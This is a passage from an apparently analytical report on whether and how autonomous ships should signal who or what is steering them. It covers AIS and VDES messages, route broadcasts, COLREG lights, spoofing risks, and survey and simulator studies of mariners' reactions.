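The IMO also decided that the extra functions of VDES are not a substitute for AIS. This protects the many ships that will have only AIS after 2028. An autonomous ship that announced its mode only over the fast VDES link would reach only other VDES users. Until most ships have VDES, it would have to send the essential facts over AIS too, and could keep the fast link for the details.

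Much of the information should already be on board, since the MASS Code calls for machine-readable navigation data and an indicator showing where control is located. An installer would have to connect that indicator to the transmitter and add data on whether a person or a program is in control.

### Sharing a route

A ship or an authority can already send a route by AIS. The format in IALA's *Route information* is for sending it to a named station, and a similar message goes to every station in range. (IALA is the International Organization for Marine Aids to Navigation, which sets standards for buoys, lighthouses and traffic services.) The message contains a start time, a duration and a list of waypoints, the positions where the ship expects to turn. Each waypoint takes 55 bits, so a message that fills three AIS time slots holds about eight.

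Between 2015 and 2019, the European project Sea Traffic Management Validation equipped about 300 ships and 13 ports to exchange voyage information. In its ship-to-ship service, a ship broadcast its next seven waypoints over AIS. An officer on another ship could select the broadcasting ship on the electronic chart and see its waypoints joined by a line. The project showed that crewed ships could exchange routes, but it did not show how closely an autonomous ship would keep to the route it sent.

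A route plan in the newer S-421 format can also contain planned speeds and how far the ship may stray to either side of each leg. From the plan's times and speeds, the receiving system can work out where both ships will be at each moment and how close they will come. An ordinary AIS display makes this calculation as if each ship will keep its present course and speed.

Suppose a container ship is heading north at 12 knots. An autonomous coaster, three miles north and three miles west of it, is heading east at the same speed. The bearing is constant and they will collide in 15 minutes unless one of them acts. The coaster has the container ship on its starboard side and must give way. But the coaster's broadcast route turns 90 degrees to starboard in nine minutes, where its channel bends south. If it follows the route, the ships will pass port to port, 1.2 miles apart.

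The route would be valuable to the container ship's officer, who would otherwise see no sign of a turn until the coaster was within 1.7 miles, and might well have acted by then.

Suppose a dredger is blocking the bend, and the coaster's software decides to carry on east until it has passed the dredger. When the coaster reaches the point where it should have turned, the ships are only six minutes from colliding. AIS repeats voyage details every six minutes. If the coaster repeated its route at that interval, and interference spoiled the first transmission of the new route, the old one could stay on the officer's screen until the ships collided. The coaster should send the amended route at once, repeat it every few seconds and cancel the old one with the code that the AIS format has for this. The officer's display should also give an alarm when a ship leaves its declared track.

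A voyage plan may not show how a ship will move in an encounter, because it describes where the ship will go if nothing gets in its way. Under the MASS Code, the master should approve the plan and any change to it, but avoiding another ship is a separate task that software may perform by itself. A ship could therefore broadcast its approved plan while its collision-avoidance program steered it somewhere else. To be useful in an encounter, the message would need to include the path the program has chosen for the next several minutes. Programs that recalculate this path every second would have to keep the same path long enough to announce it.

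### Negotiation between ships

A ship that shares its planned route leaves other ships to adjust to it. Researchers have also designed software that would let ships negotiate their courses, often in rounds. In each round, every ship sends its neighbours the course it intends to follow. It then calculates how much the total risk would fall if it alone changed course, and sends them that figure too. Only the ship that would reduce the risk most changes course, and the rounds continue until no ship could reduce it further by changing course alone.

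Suppose three ships calculate their joint risk as 10 on some scale. A turn by the ferry would reduce it to 3, a turn by the tanker to 6 and a turn by the coaster to 8. The ferry turns because that reduces the risk most, and the next round starts from 3. Only one ship changes course at a time, so the ships don't keep getting in each other's way like two people in a corridor who step to the same side.

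The radio traffic is manageable. Ten ships that each sent two one-slot messages per round would use 100 slots in five rounds, about 2% of what AIS can carry in a minute. Ships that don't take part are harder to deal with. The software has to predict what a yacht without a transmitter will do, and the other ships' agreed courses may leave the yacht with nowhere to go.

The calculation also doesn't account for which vessel has to give way. If the ferry is the stand-on vessel, the lowest-risk solution requires it to break Rule 17. Designers can add a penalty for such moves, but then the software will sometimes choose a worse passing distance to avoid breaking the rules. Where ferries already keep clear by local custom, as between Sweden and Denmark, negotiation would at least let them announce each time that they will do so.

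Acknowledgement is a further weakness. AIS sets automatically confirm that they have received a message addressed to them, but ITU limits these confirmations to the radio link and leaves any other acknowledgement to other means. A confirmation shows that the other ship's set received the proposal, not that an officer or a program has accepted it. Even an explicit acceptance can get lost, so the ship that sent it cannot be sure that it arrived. A confirmation of the acceptance could get lost too, and no number of extra messages removes this doubt completely.

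The safest proposals do no harm if the other ship misses them. If the give-way vessel says "I am turning to starboard to pass astern of you", a missed message does no harm because the other ship should hold its course either way. "You turn and I will hold my course" is dangerous if it reverses the duties under COLREG and only one ship treats it as agreed.

### Traffic services and voices from ashore

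A vessel traffic service (VTS) is a shore station that monitors ships by radar, AIS and radio. In busy waters, it may know more about the traffic than any one ship does. IALA's *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024), a draft guideline, proposes that these stations should know at all times who is in command of each ship and how to reach them. VTS systems should be able to identify a ship as conventional, automated or autonomous, and to display whether its master or a remote operations centre is in command. If the link between a ship and its operations centre fails, the VTS systems should be able to receive and show information from the centre.

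This comes closer than the MASS Code to a requirement to announce control state. But the announcement would go to the VTS, and a VTS can comply with IALA's main recommendation without following the guideline. The draft refers to sharing information with "relevant stakeholders" but does not specifically call for telling nearby ships who is in command. A VTS operator could easily tell them by voice, "Coaster inbound at the north buoy is under remote control," but most of the sea has no VTS.

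An earlier paper, IALA's *Implications of MASS from a VTS perspective* (2021), went further, saying that a VTS should be able to ask the operations centre to take back control of a fully autonomous ship, which would make it remotely controlled. Knowing when that happened would be useful to other ships.

Other ships might hear an exchange on ordinary VHF, because everyone on the channel can listen to both sides. A ferry master learns a good deal from what the traffic service tells other ships. Other ships don't receive data sent to a single ship. IALA therefore wants all participating ships to receive the same meaning as they would by voice, if necessary by using voice and data in parallel. It also expects every participating ship to be able to use both.

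When a ship has nobody aboard, its VHF set receives a voice call and a data link carries the sound to an operator ashore. The operator's reply returns over the link, and the ship transmits it from its aerial. The officer on the other ship hears an ordinary reply, perhaps after a delay of half a second or more if the link runs through a satellite in a high orbit. The MASS Code extends the SOLAS rules on working language to remote operators, so they should be able to use English for safety calls as bridge officers do.

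AIS makes radio calls between ships more reliable by giving the ship's name, since an officer who calls "the ship on my port bow" may get an answer from the wrong ship. A mode message could also show whether to expect a person to answer, and on which channel.

Unlike voice calls, broadcasts from the ship can continue if the data link to the operator fails. The operator would lose the ship's radio along with its controls, just when other mariners are most likely to call, but the ship's software could still switch its mode message to "no operator" and send a text such as "LINK LOST, HOLDING COURSE AT 4 KNOTS". In the earlier example of a ship in a fallback state, this would have given the ferry's crew information that the lights could not convey.

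### Missing, false and stale data

The most obvious objection is that many people would never receive the message. Kayaks and small pleasure boats without AIS would miss it, and some vessels that have AIS switch it off. Fishermen may do so to hide a good fishing ground, smugglers to avoid detection, and merchant crews to avoid attack. However, a ship can use both a lamp and a radio message.

A missing mode message would also be ambiguous, because the ship might have a crew at the helm, an old transmitter or a fault. Most AIS fields default to "not available" when data is missing, and a control-state field should do the same. If the default meant "crewed", every ship that had not updated its equipment would be reported as crewed, even though nobody had checked.

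Some data is wrong because officers have to update it by hand and sometimes forget, so a ship may leave port with its status still set to "moored". Control state could be more accurate, because a computer on the ship can report a handover as it happens. Free text such as the destination would still depend on someone typing it correctly.

An attacker can transmit false messages, for example by inventing a ship or sending a false route in a real ship's name. The digital signatures in VDES should make this harder once ships use them and authorities can issue and withdraw the keys. But ordinary AIS sets will keep accepting unsigned messages for years.

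An attacker can also feed false data to the ship's own instruments, and a signature does not prevent this. The U.S. Coast Guard understands that the overwhelming majority of position sensors connected to AIS use GPS. A ship that receives a false GPS signal would sign and broadcast a false position, even if its operator is honest. Arnaoot (2025), in *Navigating the Uncharted Waters*, cites an experiment in which researchers from Texas used false signals to shift a yacht's track in the Mediterranean by about 100 metres.

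Arnaoot proposes that autonomous ships compare GPS with an inertial system, which works out position from the ship's accelerations and turns and needs no outside signal. Such systems drift by 0.1 to 1 nautical mile an hour. A sudden jump of a mile in the GPS position would stand out, but an attacker could avoid detection by moving the false position more slowly than the inertial system normally drifts, which is about 30 metres a minute for a poor system and 3 metres a minute for a good one.

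Other ships can check a broadcast position against the radar echo. If the two disagree, the officer should trust the radar and ignore the broadcast route. There is no comparable way to check whether software is steering, so a false mode message could go unnoticed for a whole voyage.

Too much accurate information can also be a problem. Twenty ships with seven waypoints each would add 140 points to a chart that already shows depths, buoys and radar echoes. It would be better to show a ship's route only when the officer selects it or when it is due to pass close to the officer's own ship, and to show control state as a small mark on the ship's symbol.

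The AIS channels could also fill up. In 2018 the ITU's working party was already looking for ways to relieve them. If 300 ships within range each report every ten seconds, they use 40% of the slots. If each also broadcasts a three-slot route once a minute, the share rises to 60%. When fewer than half the slots are free, Class B "SO" sets lengthen their reporting interval from 15 seconds to 30 on boats making 14 to 23 knots, and from five seconds to 15 on faster boats. The large ships' announcements would therefore make fast small boats harder to follow. This is a good reason to keep the AIS message to a few bits and move routes to VDES.

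### Plans, rules and agreements

The hardest objection is legal, because an officer who can see another ship's plan may navigate by it instead of by COLREG. In the coaster example, the officer might wait for the promised turn even though the bearing was steady and the coaster, which had to give way, had not yet acted. Under COLREG, a broadcast route does not change which ship must give way. Rule 7 would still require the officer to treat the steady bearing as a risk of collision, and the coaster would still have to act early.

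Supporters can reply that officers form expectations even without a declared plan, as the pilot who misjudged the St. Germain did. A declared plan is better evidence of what a ship will do than habit is, as long as the officer keeps checking it against what the ship does.

The question is harder for a stand-on vessel whose own route includes a turn. Rule 17 requires it to keep its course and speed. In 1908 the English Court of Appeal, in a case about the steamship Roanoke, read those words to mean the course and speed of the manoeuvre that the other ship knew the vessel was carrying out. The Roanoke had slowed to pick up a pilot, which the other ship could have expected.

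On that reasoning, a broadcast route might allow a stand-on ship to turn at its next waypoint, because the other ship had received notice. But a second ship nearby might have no VDES, or its officer might not have selected the route. The same turn could then comply with Rule 17 towards one ship and breach it towards the other. A court would also have to decide whether an officer "knows" a route that was available on a screen but that nobody had opened.

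States could avoid most of this by declaring that a broadcast plan is information only, that it creates no right of way and that silence never counts as consent. Ships could still agree on a manoeuvre where COLREG already provides for it, as with overtaking in a narrow channel. After a collision, an owner might still have to explain why the ship departed from its plan, since the ship's records would show what it had broadcast. Some owners may therefore prefer to broadcast nothing.

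## What exactly a display should tell other ships

States need to decide which fact a display should convey before they choose between a lamp and a radio message. Supporters of a display have at least four in mind: nobody is aboard, software is steering, the ship cannot currently detect or avoid others, or the ship is about to take a particular action. Any of these can be true without the rest. For example, an experienced captain ashore can closely control a ship with nobody aboard, and a crewed ship that loses its steering may be unable to avoid others.

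### What a mariner could do with each fact

Knowing that a ship has no one aboard matters most to people who need its help or want to help it. If there is no crew, a sailor in a liferaft cannot expect someone to throw a line, and if the ship is empty, firefighters need not search the cabins. The IMO Code calls for rescue equipment that people can use without a crew's help, and a way for anyone picked up to talk to the operations centre.

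Knowing that a ship has no one aboard is of little use in a crossing, because a program or a person ashore may be steering it perfectly well. It does show that the master is ashore, since every ship under the Code has a human master, who should be aboard if anyone else is. A ship that leaves port with no one aboard normally stays that way, so a permanent mark, such as a painted word or an entry in the ship's fixed AIS data, is a better way to show this than a lamp that goes on and off.

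Officers who know that software is steering another ship can avoid a few specific mistakes, such as relying on a local custom or waiting for somebody on the other bridge to wave. Porathe's purple light would show that software is steering, but because programs differ, it would not show officers how to adjust. They could only allow more room, which is sensible near any ship.

CHIRP Maritime's *Collision Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels* describes an encounter in which knowing that a craft was uncrewed would probably have helped very little. A large ship in the North Atlantic met two small autonomous craft about 45 minutes apart. The second seemed to be drifting and would have passed 0.2 miles to starboard, so the ship turned to port to widen the gap to 0.4 or 0.5 miles. As the ship came closer, the craft sped up to about 5 knots, fast enough to cover half a mile in six minutes,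 and started to cross the ship's bow. The ship had to turn again immediately. Having just passed a similar craft, the officer may well have known that this one was uncrewed, but did not know that it was about to move.

An officer has the clearest reason to act when a display shows that another ship cannot detect or avoid others. An officer on a stand-on vessel would not have to wait to see whether that ship gives way, as Rule 17 normally requires, and could arguably turn several minutes sooner. COLREG already has two red lights for ships that cannot manoeuvre, which gives some support to people who want no new signal. But those lights do not obviously cover a ship with a working rudder and failed cameras, or one whose operator has disabled its avoidance system, as happened before a collision in Baltimore.

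Other mariners would also like to know whether an autonomous ship has detected their own vessel. Porathe suggests an online chart that shows every vessel the ship has observed. An officer whose ship was missing from the chart would know to keep clear. Few people would have time to consult it in a close encounter, and a kayaker probably wouldn't open it at all. However, the chart could tell each observer whether they had been detected, which no lamp could do.

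The last of the four facts, an imminent manoeuvre, is useful whoever is steering. In American waters, as Marine Link points out, power-driven vessels of 20 metres or more must carry a radiotelephone, and the person on watch must use it when necessary to announce the vessel's intentions. This supports radio announcements by both crewed and autonomous ships.

An officer's response to another ship should depend most on whether that ship is unable to keep out of the way and whether it is about to manoeuvre. Either can be true of a crewed ship. The fact that a ship has no crew aboard, or that software is steering it, is mostly an indirect clue to these two things.

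### Why "autonomous" is not one state

The IMO Code lets crew, remote operators or software perform each of its four navigation tasks, which allows 81 combinations. An officer on another ship mainly needs to know which of the three is handling collision avoidance. A single mode label for the whole ship could leave that unclear.

According to Porathe, an autopilot steers Norway's coastal express, Hurtigruten, along its planned track, including turns, for most of the route from Bergen to Kirkenes, while an officer stays on the bridge to avoid collisions with other ships. Porathe's light would be off even though software is steering, because he counts a ship as autonomous only when a program also makes the decisions. If a rule required the light whenever software moved the rudder, most merchant ships in open water would show it, and other ships would learn almost nothing from it.

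The commission that regulates shipping on the Rhine grades automation on a scale from 0 to 5. The Society of Maritime Industries, a British trade association, reprints the scale in its code of practice for autonomous ships. At level 2, software handles steering and propulsion, and the boatmaster does everything else. At level 3, the software also avoids collisions, but the boatmaster must be ready to step in. At level 4, the software must also handle its own failures.

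The commission found that some pilot projects had trouble choosing a single level because a combination fitted them better. In 2022, it removed remote control from the definitions, reasoning that remote control is not in itself automation. A display based on one scale would have the same problems.

Remote operation also comes in several forms. Zhang and colleagues distinguish operators who control a ship in real time from those who supervise it. A supervisor may be following the situation and deciding whether to take over, or may be on standby until the system alerts them that it needs help. U.S. Coast Guard guidance has similar categories for manual operation and for a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. An officer who calls the ship on VHF can expect an informed answer from an operator who is steering it, but perhaps not from one who was on standby.

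The first autonomous merchant ships that many crews meet may have people on board but nobody on the bridge. In June 2026, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the navigation software company Avikus and the classification society ABS agreed to study such a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a 325,000-tonne ore carrier (MarineLink, *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge*, 2026). The crew would leave the bridge only in defined low-risk conditions, such as on an ocean passage. Polaris plans to define those conditions using data from its own voyages, including how fast crews respond.

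Avikus expects this to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the IMO Code. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* adds that DNV has approved Avikus's existing navigation support system and that HD Hyundai fits it as standard on new ships, so the concept could spread quickly if it works.

A mark for "nobody aboard" would presumably never apply to the ore carrier. The useful fact would be that its bridge is empty, but someone would probably return to it as another ship approached. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) lists operators' ability to reach the bridge when required among its risk control measures.

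Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to reach the bridge and take over, and the company wants this done before any other ship is within six miles. Two ships closing at 25 knots cover about four miles in that time, so the system has to call the officer when they are about ten miles apart. If a lamp showing autonomous mode had a range of three miles, other ships would see it only when the officer was late, which is when they would benefit from the warning.

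### One voyage, three displays

Suppose a harbour crew steers a coaster out of port and leaves by launch. Software takes over, and an operator ashore supervises. Under the limits the flag state approved, the ship can carry on normally for five minutes without its data link, a condition the Code would call a degraded state. It must then enter a fallback state, slowing from 12 knots to 4 and holding its course, although its software can still turn to avoid other ships. Later the link returns and the operator takes the controls.

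The table compares a lamp that is on whenever software is steering, a signal with several settings, and a broadcast of the ship's planned route and times.

| Event | Lamp | Signal with several settings | Broadcast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00: crew steers out of port | Off. Correct, but a ship that has no such lamp looks the same | "Crew". Correct | Correct until the crew has to avoid other traffic |
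| 09:00: software takes over in open sea | On. Correct | "Software, supervised". Correct | Correct until the software turns for another ship |
| 13:00: shore link fails | Still on. Correct, but does not show that the operator can't reply | "Software, supervised" until the ship detects the failure, then "software, unsupervised" | Still correct |
| 13:05: ship enters fallback state | Still on. Does not show that anything has changed | "Fallback". Correct, but does not show what the ship will do | Wrong until the ship withdraws it. The ship is two miles behind its plan by 13:20 |
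| 13:40: operator ashore takes over | Off. Correct, but suggests a crew on board | "Remote operator", perhaps before the operator understands the traffic | Missing or wrong until the operator approves a new plan |

The lamp is never strictly false, but it stays on through three steps in which other ships should expect different behavior from the coaster. Suppose another ship is closing at 24 knots, and its officer first sees the lamp from three miles away, just as the link fails. When the coaster slows down five minutes later, the ships are a mile apart and the lamp looks the same.

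The master has to approve any new plan, but the coaster's master is ashore and out of contact. The ship can therefore only withdraw its old route, unless the master approved a fallback in advance.

The signal with several settings does best, but it would suit radio better than lights, because mariners could hardly learn five new colours or flashing patterns. Even on radio, it would help to report separately who is avoiding collisions, whether the avoidance system is working and whether a person can answer a call. If each of these three fields included a value for "unknown", they would need six bits in total, but large ships' AIS position reports have had only three spare bits.

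If ships get only one new lamp, it might be better to light it when nobody can intervene than whenever software is steering. On this voyage, it would be on from 13:00 to 13:40, when other ships have most reason to be careful. But mariners would rarely see it and might forget what it meant.

### How a display can be wrong

A mode signal that takes its setting directly from the control system can still be wrong if an installer connects it to the wrong part. It could be connected to the Code's indicator of where control lies, or to the steering gear, so that it shows the source of the latest rudder order.

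A ship's control indicator may not match what is actually steering it. For example, if an operator ashore has control and the onboard avoidance program overrides them to miss a yacht, the indicator still shows "ashore" while software moves the rudder. The source of the rudder order is better evidence of what is steering, but the indicator is a better guide to who will answer the radio.

Investigators could find such discrepancies if the ship kept the right records. The Society of Maritime Industries suggests recording which operations centre has control, every handover, and the rudder orders both as sent and as received. IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), which contains proposals by Spain and the United Arab Emirates, includes draft text under which a ship would automatically store the time of any degraded operation or fallback response. The adopted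 Code includes only a general duty to keep logs. If states require a mode signal, they should also require a record of what it showed, because a court would want to compare that with the record of who had control.

A broken lamp can also mislead. If a lit lamp means that software is steering, a blown fuse makes the ship look as if a person is steering, which is more dangerous than the opposite mistake. A radio message can avoid this if the control system has to renew it every few seconds and the transmitter switches to "unknown" when the renewals stop.

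Designers also have to decide how quickly the signal should react. If a data link drops for ten seconds in every minute, a signal that follows it exactly will change 120 times an hour. Waiting two minutes before each change would steady the signal, but ships closing at 24 knots would be 0.8 nautical miles closer together by the time an officer on the other ship learned of a real failure. The signal should therefore show a lost link at once, but show a restored one only after it has stayed up for a while.

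Handovers are a particular problem because operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, according to the research that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. The Code calls for operators to have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation and assume responsibility, but also for an override that takes effect immediately. In an emergency, an operator may therefore have the controls before understanding the traffic. If understanding it takes three minutes, ships closing at 20 knots come a nautical mile nearer while the signal already shows "remote operator". A separate setting for "changing over" would be more accurate.

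Even an alert remote operator may see less than other ships would assume from the signal. Margat and Stadermann estimate that a camera system able to pick out objects five kilometres away in every direction would need to send about 150 megabits of video a second, more than a satellite link or medium-range radio cell can carry. The video and the operator's steering orders also arrive late.

Britain deals with the delay by limiting speed. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 705 (M) Amendment 1 Remotely operated unmanned vessels (ROUVs)* (2026), which covers craft from 2.5 to just under 4.5 metres long, requires them to go slowly enough that a delay in detecting a hazard does not prevent them from complying with COLREG. This limit protects other people better than a signal that only identifies the operator as human.

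The hardest error to prevent occurs when a system has lost some of its ability without detecting the loss. Under the Code, each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its design limits. But if salt covers a camera lens, the software may register an empty sea, and the display will keep showing normal operation. A ship is in what the Code terms an "unsafe state" when faults or failures have taken it outside its limits and it has not reached a fallback state. Other ships most need the signal then, but if it depends on the ship's own diagnosis, it is also at its least reliable.

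### When a fallback state justifies two red lights

Two red lights would warn other officers not to rely on a ship in a fallback state to keep clear. But only some fallback states meet COLREG's test for "not under command", which requires both an exceptional cause and an inability to manoeuvre as the Rules require:

| What the ship does in its fallback state | Can it keep out of the way? | Signal by night |
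|---|---|---|
| Slows down, with detection and steering working | Yes | Ordinary lights |
| Stops, but can restart at once | Yes | Ordinary lights |
| Stops, and cannot restart until an operator resets it | No | Two red lights |
| Anchors | Not while at anchor | Anchor lights |
| Holds its course with steering working but detection lost | Only by luck | Arguable |

The coaster described above never qualifies, because its software can turn to avoid other ships throughout the voyage. Only a new signal or a radio message could show that it had lost contact with its operator.

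A fallback state can be an exceptional circumstance even though the designers defined it in advance and the flag state approved it, just as steering failure is exceptional even though crews plan for it. Whether it is exceptional depends on the cause. A data link failure after a lightning strike qualifies, but if the link fails behind the same headland on every voyage, the failure is not exceptional and the operator should change the route or put somebody on board.

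A ship that can no longer detect other vessels is harder to classify. A crewed ship whose look-out has left the bridge is breaking Rule 5. It does not qualify as "not under command", and an owner should not gain priority by neglecting the look-out. But a ship that cannot detect a ferry cannot give way to it, even if its steering works. If the detection system fails suddenly at sea and no operator can take over, the two red lights seem justified. The ship should also slow down or stop, since it would be dangerous at 12 knots whatever lights it showed. If the owner knew about the fault before the ship sailed, showing the lights would not excuse the decision to sail.

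Small vessels usually don't have to show signals for "not under command" or "restricted in ability to manoeuvre", but the Maritime and Coastguard Agency recommends that operators of the craft covered by its notice consider fitting the lights or carrying smaller day signals. These craft may not exceed six knots, and a person must supervise them constantly and be able to take control at any time. The most obvious time to show the two red "not under command" lights is when that control fails.

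The notice also requires a plan for recovering a craft after a sustained loss of control or contact. If the craft meets a danger that directly threatens its navigation or that of nearby vessels, its operations centre must tell those vessels and the coastguard. A drifting craft that nobody can steer seems to be such a danger itself. The operator can report it by telephone even if the craft's lights and radio have failed.

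## How mariners respond to autonomous ships in surveys, simulators and sea trials

A signal showing who or what is steering a ship would change no legal duty, so it is worth having only if it leads the people who see it to steer more safely. They might give the ship useful extra room, take advantage of it, or behave as before. Researchers have asked several hundred seafarers what they would like, but have watched far fewer steer around a ship labelled as crewed or uncrewed. There is hardly any public record of how ordinary traffic behaves around a real autonomous ship.

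### What seafarers ask for

Miyoshi and colleagues ran their survey between November 2020 and February 2021. Of the 130 respondents, 104 worked for two shipping companies, 20 were pilots and six worked for a maritime training agency. The researchers asked how the look-out rule should change when autonomous ships arrive. The most popular answer, which 75.4% ticked, was to find out first whether the other ship was autonomous and then to navigate to suit its characteristics.

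Respondents also ticked what they wanted to know about these ships, and their most common choices were things a lamp does not convey. How the ships behave in traffic with more than three vessels came first (77.7%), followed by the design guidelines for their programs (71.5%), when they turn or slow down (66.9%), and at what distance or speed they would cross ahead of another ship without turning (58.5%).

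The survey's very high support for radio signals and lights is probably due in part to the wording of the question. The researchers asked what methods "should be taken to help identify MASS at sea", which assumes that other ships ought to be able to identify them. The published answers do not include leaving MASS unmarked.

Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022), in *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, did offer that choice. They surveyed 223 deck officers, from third mates to captains and pilots, in early 2021. In each of 18 questions, the officers compared a present rule with an amended version and chose the one that would better preserve safety, or answered that the two were equal. The survey concerned ships with nobody on board, under either remote or software control. These are some of the results:

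| Proposed amendment | Keep the present rule | Equal | Amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous ships show an all-round light in a new colour | 21.1% | 6.7% | 72.2% |
| Autonomous ships must use separate traffic lanes | 36.8% | 13.0% | 50.2% |
| Sensors may do the "hearing" of fog signals | 39.9% | 19.3% | 40.8% |
| Risk of collision means passing within 0.5 miles in 6 minutes | 90.6% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
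| A "readily apparent" turn is at least 15 degrees | 93.3% | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The light was the most popular amendment in the survey. The officers preferred the present text of the rules in 13 of the 18 questions and rejected every proposal to add numbers to it, so they did not support the light simply because they liked change. Their support is therefore better evidence than the Kobe figures, although the percentages for a light are similar.

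It is less clear what the officers wanted the light to mean. Many wrote that they wanted to know whether a vessel was manned, which Porathe's purple light would not indicate. A ship controlled by a person ashore would show the light these officers voted for, but not Porathe's.

Hannaford and colleagues also asked respondents who had not insisted on the present rule to choose between a purple and a turquoise light. Of the 169 who answered, 59.8% chose purple and 40.2% turquoise. The questionnaire only named the colours, so the answers don't show which lamp respondents could recognise from three miles away. Many added that the light should flash and that there should also be a day shape.

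Neither sample represents the world's seafarers. Hannaford and colleagues recruited through professional networks and personal contacts, and fewer than half of the 562 participants finished the questionnaire, which took 78 minutes on average. People with strong views on autonomous ships were presumably more likely to finish. In the Kobe survey, 90 of the 130 respondents were Japanese, and answers sometimes differed greatly by nationality. At the larger shipping company, 68.6% of the non-Japanese seafarers thought that autonomous ships would require changes to the rules on restricted visibility, compared with 12.8% of their Japanese colleagues. If opinions on lights vary as much, the overall percentage depends heavily on the mix of nationalities in the sample.

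Hannaford and colleagues note a tension between many officers' view that an autonomous ship should count as a vessel like any other and most officers' wish to be able to tell it apart. The two views are compatible if an identifying light only gives information, as a pilot vessel's does. But the officers evidently expected to act on the information, and the questionnaire asked about rules, so it could not show how they would do so.

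### How people steer around a labelled ship

In *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels* (2023), Conceição, Sousa and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to a vessel when told it is unmanned. They showed 110 people six encounters on a computer: four crossings, one overtaking and one head-on meeting. Each time, they described the other vessel at random as manned, unmanned or of unknown control mode. The label did not change which COLREG rule applied, and the researchers explained the rule just before each encounter so that poor knowledge of it would not distort the results. The participants then chose when to act, how far to turn and how much to change speed.

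In a later stage, 33 participants steered through similar encounters in a simulator that recorded their actions. On average, they passed closer to ships labelled "manned" than to those labelled "unmanned" or "unknown". They also tended to take longer before passing the "unmanned" and "unknown" ships. The researchers suggest that participants were giving themselves more time and distance to assess an unfamiliar situation.

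The evidence is thin. In the computer exercise, the label made a statistically significant difference in only a few cases, and the researchers say they would have needed more participants to confirm the general trend. If the 110 people were split evenly among the labels, about 37 saw each one in a given encounter. With groups of that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. If the simulator group was also split evenly, 11 people saw each label, and the difference would have to be larger than a whole standard deviation. The researchers also had three measures for each of six encounters. If they tested all 18 in the usual way, one would probably look significant by chance.

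Of the 110 participants, 73 were cadets and 30 served in the navy, while only five worked in merchant shipping, so they were not typical watchkeepers either. The label made more difference to people with less training, so experienced merchant officers might react less to it. But their habits might be harder to change if a signal did call for a different response.

The "unknown" label is perhaps the most interesting part of the experiment, because every unmarked ship will fall into that category to some extent as autonomous ships become common. At present, an officer who sees no special signal assumes without thinking that a ship has a crew. If officers start keeping further away from all unmarked ships, leaving autonomous ships unmarked would leave everyone with less space, while a reliable signal would let officers treat crewed ships as they do now. Conceição and colleagues conclude that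 designers need to find ways to identify vessels precisely. That is reasonable, but the label in their study was always correct and impossible to miss, whereas a purple lamp two miles away might be wrong or go unnoticed.

Keeping more distance is also not always better navigation. In the open sea, it uses a little more fuel. In a traffic lane, an officer who swings wide of an autonomous ship may come too close to a third vessel. If the officer's own ship is the stand-on vessel, an early turn could disrupt the manoeuvre the software is about to make. The researchers assumed that every decision was an attempt to avoid the other vessel safely and did not grade the decisions, so their results show that people behaved differently but not that they behaved better.

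The participants' stated attitudes were a poor guide to their behaviour. Their overall confidence in autonomous ships averaged 3.2 on a five-point scale, slightly positive, although they rated their familiarity with them at only 2.6. The researchers found no significant difference in steering between the more confident half and the less confident half, so people can apparently approve of autonomous ships and still keep away from them. Regulators should therefore be cautious about using the two opinion surveys to predict what officers would do on seeing a light.

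There was no evidence in the experiment that people crowd a ship because they know a machine is steering it. If anything, participants gave it more room. But they had nothing to gain by making the other ship give way, and they were new to autonomous ships. The experiment was also too short to show how a skipper in a hurry would act after meeting the same cautious ship 20 times.

### Ships that surprise people and ships that talk

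How a ship behaves may matter more than its label. For *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, a 2025 thesis at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, Baldvinsson had seven experienced navigators meet a ship at close quarters in a realistic simulator. All seven thought the ship was breaking the rules. Most trusted it little and found it hard to keep track of the situation, and the simulator data showed them adapting their manoeuvres from one scenario to the next.

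Baldvinsson also tracked the navigators' eyes and asked how hard they had worked. Those who said they had worked harder spent less time actively manoeuvring. The correlation was moderate (−0.54) and only just significant (p = 0.045). A correlation of that size would not be significant with seven data points, so the analysis presumably counted each navigator more than once, which makes the result weaker than it looks. One participant used the VHF radio, and Baldvinsson suggests that the outcome of such a call may affect how predictable the other ship seems.

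The thesis did not compare a labelled ship with an unlabelled one, so it cannot show whether a signal would have helped. It does show a difficulty with relying on one, because an officer who sees a ship apparently ignoring COLREG already has good reason to keep clear, and a lamp would mainly explain why the ship was behaving that way. To be more useful, the lamp would have to change the officer's behaviour before the ship did anything odd, and the Portuguese experiment is almost the only evidence on whether it would.

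An officer who is unsure what another ship is doing can call it on the radio, and developers are trying to make software that can answer. *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, by Hodne, Skåden and colleagues, describes a working prototype that could discuss a ship's status, decisions and intentions in ordinary language. In a ship simulator it gave coherent answers, but participants found it less trustworthy than a human officer. Its speech lacked natural intonation, and participants felt it could not collaborate. It also had no connection to the system steering the ship, so some of its answers were wrong.

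The most serious of these faults is the missing connection between the voice and the steering software, because a fluent voice can make a false intention convincing. If the voice announces a turn to starboard when the software is about to turn the ship to port, the officer is worse off than with no answer. Low trust was therefore appropriate in this case. A fair test of whether people will trust a talking ship would need a voice that reports the software's planned manoeuvres.

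In 2025 the British company Marine AI began sea trials around Plymouth and Portsmouth of uncrewed boats that use large language models to talk to other vessels as a human operator would, according to SWZ|Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025). These trials could show whether crews accept a spoken intention from a machine. A convincingly human voice could also make it harder for crews to recognise who or what is steering, unless the boat is identified as uncrewed at the start of the call.

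### Displays for people in small boats

Most of this research concerns trained officers, although people in kayaks and small motorboats have the least information. Even research on "automation transparency", meaning how well people can see what an automated system is doing and why, has concentrated on the system's own operators. For their review, Zhang and colleagues searched four databases with terms such as "remote operator", "human-in-the-loop" and "trust calibration", but none of their terms referred specifically to people on other vessels.

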